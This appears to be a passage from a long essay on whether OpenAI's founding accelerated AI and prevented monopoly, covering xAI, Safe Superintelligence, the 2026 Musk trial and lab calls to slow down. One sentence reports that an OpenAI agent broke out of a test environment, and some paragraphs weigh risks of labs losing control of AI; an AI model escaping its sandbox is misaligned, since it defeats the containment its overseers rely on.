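Two months before xAI's launch, Musk told a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023, "I think there should be a significant third horse in the race" (Fortune, 2023). The other two were Google and OpenAI, which Microsoft backed. Kyle Kosic, who had moved from OpenAI to xAI, said he thought "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk was making the counterweight argument again. In 2015 he wanted a second laboratory to counter the first, and in 2023 he wanted a third to counter the other two. This reasoning has no stopping point, because anyone who distrusts the existing laboratories has the same reason to start another. Each new laboratory also makes it harder to arrange a pause like the one Musk had just asked for.

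Musk set up xAI as a for-profit company, dropping the nonprofit half of the 2015 plan, although he said in a CNBC interview that May that he disagreed with companies profiting from AI, according to Fortune (2023). He recruited Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as a safety adviser. Musk's own theory of alignment is that an AI that is curious and seeks the truth above all will want humanity to flourish. Few alignment researchers would rely on that, because an AI could be curious about people without caring what happens to them.

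Most of xAI's first twelve staff (counting Musk) had worked at Google or DeepMind. As with OpenAI's early hires, much of their work at xAI probably replaced AI work they would have done elsewhere.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he joined other directors in a failed attempt to remove Altman. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "one goal and one product," a safe superintelligence, and planned to improve their AI's abilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead. Because they would sell nothing until they had built it, they expected to avoid the commercial pressure that Sutskever had seen at OpenAI.

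Sutskever still believed that careful people should be at the front, but he dropped most of the rest of the 2015 plan. His company, Safe Superintelligence, publishes almost nothing, so it doesn't share its methods with Alexander's Dr. Amoral. But outsiders can't check how careful it is, which was Hibbard's complaint about secrecy. Hoffman's objection to adding a competitor also applies in full. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product, so they evidently thought it might win.

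Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She and her colleagues said that knowledge of how to train the best systems was too concentrated in a few laboratories. They wanted to publish more and build AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs. OpenAI's founders said something similar in 2015 about distributing AI widely. Thinking Machines promised to work on safety, but its founders did not present it as the careful alternative to a dangerous leader, so of the laboratories in this section it repeats the 2015 reasoning the least.

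Schulman, who turned down DeepMind for OpenAI in 2015, became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab after a few months at Anthropic. In January 2026 two of the lab's other founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Moves like these add little to the total amount of research, but they spread knowledge between laboratories.

### Which of them would exist without OpenAI

Anthropic probably would not exist without OpenAI. Its founders learned to build large language models there and left because of a quarrel with OpenAI's leader. Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, so he might otherwise have stayed at a large company.

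He might also have left to start a laboratory, as several Google researchers did. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's eight inventors, co-founded Cohere in 2019. Another, Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, and Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI in 2022. So Google would have lost people to start-ups even without OpenAI. But none of the three companies reached the front of the field, and in 2024 Shazeer returned to Google and Suleyman went to Microsoft. Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3 together, an advantage that a group leaving Google in 2021 would have lacked.

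Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines depended on OpenAI even more directly. Their founders could raise billions of dollars before selling anything because investors had seen what the same people had done with ChatGPT.

Musk is a harder case because he might well have started or bought an AI laboratory even if Altman had never written to him, perhaps years before 2023. He had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind more than a year before Altman's email, and he later wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla. If he had set up his own laboratory or bought one, Google would still have had a rival, possibly one that Musk controlled, and DeepMind would not have had the pursuit of AGI to itself for long. Such a laboratory might have been less successful than OpenAI, because Sutskever hesitated even over joining OpenAI and might not have joined a company that Musk ran.

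Other developers are close to the leaders in the November ranking, so the ranking doesn't show that the field would be far behind without OpenAI. Google's progress alarmed Altman in December 2025, and in July 2026 Musk said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered clearly the smartest model. Moonshot has no roots in OpenAI, but like DeepMind with Gopher, it was following a path that others had shown to work, so its success doesn't show how soon it would have built such a model alone. The ranking is better evidence of how OpenAI affected the number of competitors. Without OpenAI, Google would probably face Meta, some Chinese companies and perhaps a laboratory of Musk's, but neither of the two companies now ranked first and second.

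### Anthropic's defense of competing at the front

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, acknowledges that it is odd for Anthropic to build a technology it considers so dangerous. The company calls this "a calculated bet." It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, laboratories that focus on safety should be among the leaders rather than leave that position to developers who care less about safety.

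The condition is the first step of Altman's May 2015 email, and it has the same weakness, since it does not settle how soon AI will come. Amodei addressed this in a January 2026 essay, arguing that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would nearly as fast. This was much more plausible in 2021, when Anthropic opened, than in 2015. By then GPT-3 was public, DeepMind had trained Gopher, and a new laboratory was joining several others instead of challenging one. Anthropic's founders had helped create that situation by measuring the scaling laws and building GPT-3 at OpenAI. Someone could consistently believe that they were wrong to do that earlier work and right to start Anthropic afterward.

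"Nearly as fast" also implies some acceleration. If Anthropic brings AGI forward by, say, six months, its bet succeeds only if its presence at the front reduces the danger by more than six extra months of preparation would. To do that, it has to behave differently from the company that would otherwise take its place.

Anthropic did behave differently in 2022, when it withheld Claude from the public. Singh writes in *Anthropic* that the company's founders were afraid of starting a race, that OpenAI then started one anyway, and that the founders have told investors they are prepared to make such a decision again. The episode shows that they were willing to give up money and fame, though their restraint ended soon after ChatGPT's release.

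Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, is less encouraging about restraint. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it even if its rivals do not, but will take the other steps to control the pace of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. Its core plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic thus gives competition as a reason to pursue the kind of rapid self-improvement that Alexander and Hoffman feared.

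Companies and their lawyers write such filings to warn investors of everything that might go wrong, and Mowshowitz thinks this one understates what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Even so, a company that ranks first and still won't slow down alone cannot have much of a lead to give up. Its case for being at the front then rests on its influence through research, example and advice to governments.

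Some people who share its fears no longer accept that case. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives," and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. OpenAI had a similar split when the Amodeis left.

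### The trial of 2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their promise to run it as a nonprofit. Several witnesses testified about why OpenAI existed, though the jury did not have to consider whether founding it had been a good idea.

Musk again traced OpenAI to his argument with Page about whether it would matter if AI replaced humanity. He said he had then asked himself, "What would be the opposite of Google?" and answered "an open-source nonprofit," according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Explaining why he had resisted Musk's attempts to gain control, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," however good that person's intentions, according to AP's *Jury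 sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Both men described a fear of concentrated power, as they had in their 2015 emails, but neither told the court that they had founded OpenAI to slow the arrival of AI.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried about safety mainly when someone else was in charge. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's claim to have tried regulation before competition rests partly on that meeting. Musk also testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company.

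On May 4 Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell as a witness. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and they paid him $5,000 an hour. He said that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he considered this winner-take-all struggle a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) adds that he saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety."

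Russell's testimony supports both sides of the dispute over OpenAI's founding. If the first company to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, its rivals have much to lose by finishing second, and the race models predict that they will cut corners to avoid it, which makes a second laboratory dangerous. But Musk and Altman feared that Google would gain this same advantage, so the testimony also makes their wish for a counterweight easier to understand. Russell described the incentives that companies face but did not say who had created them.

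Russell had come closer to that subject in pretrial testimony in December 2025, when he said Hassabis had told him that DeepMind was in a race it "couldn't pull out of," according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This account is secondhand, but it agrees with Hassabis's public remarks about being locked into a commercial race. In the same testimony, Russell said that people would accept an extinction risk of perhaps 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the laboratory heads say suggests the risk is anywhere near that low. By that standard, even a small increase in risk from a new competitor would be unacceptable, and so would the risk from DeepMind working alone.

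Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept such questions away from the jury. She told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and found it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite those risks. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. They were also not asked to decide whether OpenAI had accelerated AI.

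### What Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have said

Altman made his most direct remark about acceleration in February 2023, three years before the trial, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic but meant it partly as praise, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. His reasoning depends on OpenAI's founding having brought AGI closer, so he seems to have taken the acceleration for granted and disagreed about whether it was bad.

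Brockman testified about OpenAI's mission and Musk's wish to control the company. He called the technology bigger than any corporation or individual, which explains why he wanted to work on it but doesn't show whether OpenAI made it arrive sooner.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said he now considers gradual release more important than he used to, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. This change supports OpenAI's case for releasing AI gradually.

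### Musk's admission

Two months after losing in court, Musk gave The Economist the clearest statement any of OpenAI's founders has made about acceleration. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript of the interview, he said he created OpenAI as a counterweight because Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI." Anthropic then came out of OpenAI and became the leader. He said his actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention."

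Musk's admission is awkward for him, which is a reason to believe it. In April he had told a jury that he started OpenAI for the public good, and in July he said it had contributed to something he had spent years warning against. But he also has reasons to talk this way, since it flatters him to be seen as the man who set off the most important technology of the age. He also said that "all roads lead to acceleration," so he could either be sad about it or "join the club," which is a convenient view for the owner of xAI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* similarly says his new optimism "conveniently serves his own interests."

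Musk's praise of Anthropic needs the same caution, because he is both its competitor and its supplier. He had once called its AI "misanthropic and evil," but on July 9 he wrote that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's and conceded, "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Filings that became public later in the year show that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreements run to 2029, but *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the figure as a ceiling that the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, so Anthropic may pay much less. However, the Artificial Analysis ranking later supported his claim about Anthropic's model.

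Musk's regret seems to conflict with his claim that all roads led to acceleration. If AI would have sped up without OpenAI, he has less to regret than he suggests, and if creating OpenAI made a real difference, at least one road was slower. He may have meant only that everything he tried made AI go faster, which is consistent but leaves open what would have happened if he had done nothing. He offered no dates or comparisons. There is also reason to doubt his judgment about the pace of AI, since in 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. His statement is good evidence of what he intended in 2015 and of what he now believes, but it adds little to what the history of GPT-3 and ChatGPT already suggests about how much difference OpenAI made.

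He also did not say that the acceleration was a mistake. When the interviewer reminded him of his estimate that killer robots had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, he did not withdraw it. But he said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. He and Yudkowsky now agree that OpenAI's founding sped things up but disagree about whether that was a disaster.

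Musk also offered a new version of the counterweight argument. He proposed that the leading companies give one another a week or two to test each new model before its release, and that governments step in only if a developer refuses to fix a serious danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*: "Competitors can keep each other honest." In 2015 he and Altman had expected many AIs to restrain one another without such an arrangement. Before making the proposal, Musk talked for several hours with Hassabis, the man OpenAI was founded to oppose, who was about to publish his own plan for an industry body to test models.

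The proposal depends on having several capable rivals, a situation that OpenAI's founding helped create. Companies would have a commercial motive to find fault with each other's models. Musk considered this an advantage because they would not hesitate to report a danger, but they might also exaggerate one to delay a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already exchanged information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Musk's company had not joined.

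## Whether a second laboratory kept control from one company (2015 to 2026)

In December 2026 no single company controls advanced AI. OpenAI's founders can take credit for that only if Google would otherwise have been in control. The counterweight argument, like the acceleration argument, therefore depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. If Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu would soon have caught up with Google anyway, OpenAI sped up the race less than its critics think and also did less to prevent a monopoly. Defenders of OpenAI who say a race was coming regardless therefore weaken part of the case for founding it.

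### Whether Google would have kept its lead

Google was a strong competitor in early 2018, before OpenAI had published its first GPT model. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a count of papers submitted to the main deep-learning conference, which Karpathy sent to Musk that January. Google had 83, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy put Google's share of all AI research at about a third. Papers are a poor measure of power, because some laboratories publish little, but a third is well short of a monopoly. Google's advantage in hardware was larger, if Sutskever's 2017 estimates were right.

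By the end of 2018, three years after helping to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Musk believed it had failed. He wrote that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance." On December 26, 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," according to the trial exhibits collected by Tech Emails. OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than two months later.

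Google's lead in large-scale machine learning worried Microsoft too. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella that he was "very, very worried" and that Microsoft was several years behind. The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Without OpenAI, it would probably have spent the money on its own research or on another start-up, and it could have afforded to keep spending until it caught up.

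A permanent Google monopoly therefore looks unlikely, but Google could well have led by two or three years in the early 2020s. Such a lead would matter much less in a slow takeoff than in a hard one, where even a few months might make the leader too powerful to resist.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

If Google had kept its lead, either its management or DeepMind's founders might have decided how to use it, and DeepMind tried to make sure that its founders would. After the ethics board of 2015 lapsed, DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a more independent structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to the Journal, they reasoned that a single company should not control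 such powerful AI, as OpenAI's founders had thought about Google in 2015.

Google called off the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google owned it and had been covering its losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The LessWrong *Book review* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic showed an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Hassabis could not have known that when he sold DeepMind in 2014, and by 2021 he needed Google's permission to leave.

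The failed talks are good evidence for the founders' side. Hassabis may have intended to use a long lead for safety work, but Google's management would have had the final say, which it had refused to give up. The talks went on for years without an agreement, and nobody has produced evidence that Google was about to let DeepMind go. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's success made Google less willing to give up control, which is based on the talks ending less than a year after GPT-3.

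Independence would also have solved only part of the problem. It would have freed DeepMind from Google's shareholders, but someone would still have needed the power to choose and remove its trustees. Altman's June 2015 plan for a foundation with five hand-picked governors left the same issue unresolved.

### One leader or several

The best argument for a single leader is that it can spend a year testing a system without losing customers to a rival, so it has less reason to resist regulation. A government would also have only one company and one set of data centers to monitor.

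The best argument against a single leading company is that nobody outside could restrain it. A regulator would depend on the company for much of its knowledge of advanced AI and could not consult a rival's experts. Researchers who resigned over the company's plans would have no comparable laboratory to join. If the company's AI became good enough at persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design, the government might be unable to enforce its rules.

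The two arguments concern different dangers. Adding laboratories can raise the chance that one loses control of its AI while lowering the chance that someone uses AI to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any laboratory has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and a 30 percent chance of having leaders who would use it to seize power or help others do so. With a single laboratory, those are the overall risks. With five independent laboratories, the chance that at least one loses control is 41 percent. But if one unwilling rival is enough to stop a seizure of power, it succeeds only if all five have such leaders, a chance of about 0.2 percent.

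Real laboratories would do worse on both counts. They are not independent, because competition makes each more likely to be careless. And an unwilling rival can stop a seizure of power only if its AI is about as capable as the aggressor's. Still, the example shows why people who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to regret OpenAI's founding, while those who mainly fear tyranny can defend it. The defense also assumes that the new laboratory is unlikely to seize power itself, which two of OpenAI's founders doubted within two years of its launch.

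### The control dispute of 2017

When OpenAI's leaders decided they needed investors, they also had to decide who would control the resulting company. On July 21, 2017, Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and eventually become a government project, with question marks in place of a date. Brockman did not expect at the time that a private company would keep AGI.

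In August, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis wrote up a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They were flexible about most things and would accept Musk having near-total control for the first two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

According to Brockman, Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On September 13 Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to about sixteen people, leaving him a quarter of the votes.

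A week later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they had been wrong to go along with the plan. They wrote that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and thought it would be foolish to respond by building a company in which Musk could create one.

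They also had doubts about Altman. They could not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said they could either continue OpenAI as a nonprofit or leave and start something else, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. The next morning Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018.

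The letter shows that Brockman and Sutskever took the counterweight argument seriously enough to apply it to their own side. They also admitted that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because their own shares were generous, so money had weakened their resolve even before OpenAI had any outside investors.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with its most direct answer to the worry about races. It warned that the last stage of AGI development might become a competition with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to the copy kept by ETO, a source of data on technology policy, OpenAI would settle the details case by case. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s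 what’s changing*, quotes the typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Such a promise could do a lot of good. In the race models, the danger comes from the leader's nearest rival. If that rival joins the leader, the leader's margin becomes its lead over the laboratory that was third, which may be large enough to allow more testing.

OpenAI has never publicly used the clause, though its conditions have arguably come close to being met. In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and two months later Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful laboratory, held first place in an independent ranking. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close to AGI. It could also say that Anthropic isn't careful enough, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic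 that September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Alexander noted in 2023 that nobody had settled who would judge these questions, so OpenAI can always find a reason to keep competing.

Desmarais reports that in April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that left out the promise. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is vaguer and does not require anyone to give up a lead. The original promise may still stand, because OpenAI had agreed the previous autumn that its reorganized company would publish the charter, though publishing it does not guarantee that the company will act on it.

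### Investors, the board and the restructuring

Altman found a compromise between a charity and an ordinary company. In March 2018 he was considering taking investments from four or five large corporations and capping their returns at 50 times what they put in. The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 worked roughly this way, with a higher cap for the first investors and the nonprofit's board in charge.

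The agreement with Microsoft contained another safeguard. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause's wording over the years. The founders had wanted to keep AGI from belonging to one company, and the clause applied that aim to their main investor. In 2019 OpenAI also wrote that it would license its early technology rather than build a product, because building one would mean changing its focus. It released ChatGPT three years later. The AGI clause appeared to end in April 2026, a few months before OpenAI's leaders began to speak of AGI as if it had arrived.

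The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, writing that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses in 2026 who described concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

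In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. In 2023 the employees' threat to leave was decisive, but it protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. The employees could make the threat because a rich company was ready to hire them all. In this case, competition between companies, which was supposed to keep any one of them in check, helped to defeat oversight inside OpenAI.

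Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in 2025 that the board had also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it, and the talks ended without a deal. A merger would have been the closest OpenAI had come to fulfilling the spirit of its 2018 promise.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public purpose as well as profit, and dropped the cap on investors' returns. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company and the nonprofit about 26 percent. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company keeps the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, says the charter's promise to stop competing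 survived but the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI.

The nonprofit therefore still has a good deal of power on paper, as it did in 2023. OpenAI's stated purpose has been less stable. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely." By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. It had become the kind of company its founders wanted to balance, although Google's continued strength keeps it from having the monopoly they feared.

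### How concentrated control is in 2026

OpenAI's founders feared that a single company would dominate AI, and that has not happened. Axios lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) as the four biggest laboratories. Six American companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI in September, and several Chinese developers are not far behind.

Neither OpenAI nor Google had all the users of AI chatbots, either. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. These figures don't give market shares, because the two companies count differently and many people use both products.

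Control is less dispersed than the number of laboratories suggests, however, because they depend on one another for money and computing power. Google has invested in Anthropic and agreed in 2025 to supply it with up to a million of Google's AI chips. Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. A supplier can't dictate how a laboratory trains its models, but it can refuse to sell the laboratory more hardware, and only a handful of companies sell computing on this scale.

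Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, spread control more widely. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. With a lag that short, no company can keep an ability to itself for long. But running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, and a three-month lag matters more as AI progress speeds up. Open-weight models also make a slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them.

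Control is still concentrated among a few people and companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Musk trial was a reminder of how much depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures." Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and has written that the solution is for nobody to have it. In its April 2026 principles, OpenAI warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. A second laboratory may have prevented a monopoly, but it could not give the public much say over what the leading laboratories did.

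### Whether competitors check one another

A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how competition can give both the government and users an alternative. In February Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The government labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On February 28 OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War. Desmarais reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Claude.

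Because there were several laboratories, Anthropic could not decide by itself what the American military would have, which is some protection against a company with too much power. Anthropic also lost business by refusing on principle, while the government could still find another supplier. Customers could punish OpenAI by leaving, but only because they had alternatives. Whether this supports the counterweight argument depends partly on whose judgment one trusts.

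Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he names no practice that spread this way. He also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

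### Laboratories that want to slow down together

In 2026 the leading laboratories said repeatedly that they were moving too fast. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow." The signers included Amodei and two of OpenAI's original researchers, Schulman and Zaremba.

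*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours. His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

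The second step is the one that OpenAI's founding made harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, probably because antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors. If Google were the only American company near the front, it could slow down without needing other companies to agree, though it might not choose to and nobody could easily make it. But Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory now "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

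Some laboratories have slowed down alone, though not by much. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it later said had "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for all laboratories. Anthropic is thus willing to wait only about a fifth as long on its own as it might under a law that also bound its rivals, which is a rough measure of competition's effect on caution.

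Chinese competition limits how much American companies could slow down, even if they all agreed to. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same point: "We can't pause." If Google had been the only leading American laboratory, it would have faced the same limit, provided Chinese companies had come as close to it as they are to today's leaders. OpenAI's founding therefore explains part of the difficulty of slowing down, but an agreement between American companies would not remove the rest.

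There are reasons to discount what the laboratories say. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that technology companies often publicly ask for rules while paying lobbyists to fight them, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposed audit requirements in Massachusetts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. But delaying training costs money, as did Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, which he attributed to unfinished safety work. Those actions suggest at least some of the concern is sincere.

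Rules could also increase concentration. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture," because large laboratories can absorb the cost of audits and evaluators more easily than small companies can. He has a point about fixed costs, although a law could exempt small developers. An agreement among four laboratories to limit progress would also resemble a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. The founders' worry about concentrated power applies to that agreement too, so it would need outside oversight.

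In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power," as they had believed in 2015. They also asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise each limit only after proof that safeguards were adequate. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

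The White House accord leaves those questions largely to the companies. Its terms are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

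## How much earlier AGI might come because of OpenAI

OpenAI probably brought large language models forward by a year or two, but how much sooner AGI will come as a result is harder to estimate. If it will come only a few months sooner, critics of OpenAI's founding have to argue mainly that Google lost its lead and that it is harder to get more companies to slow down. If it will come five years sooner, alignment researchers lost much of the time they had to prepare.

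### Trends in computing power and investment

If OpenAI changed the pace of AI, long-run trends might show a break soon after its launch in December 2015 or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. Then, about five years before OpenAI launched, it began doubling about every six months.

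Sevilla and colleagues found a possible new trend starting in late 2015, when large companies began training some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. But the first of these models was AlphaGo, which DeepMind had working before OpenAI launched. The researchers had fewer than 20 such models, chose them partly by intuition, and were not confident that the models formed a separate trend. The compute used to train record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

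The effect of ChatGPT's release is no easier to see in the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different sets of models.

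The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip. At the slower rate, sixfold growth would have taken almost two years instead of one. If ChatGPT caused the whole surge, it brought the supply of new chips forward by about a year.

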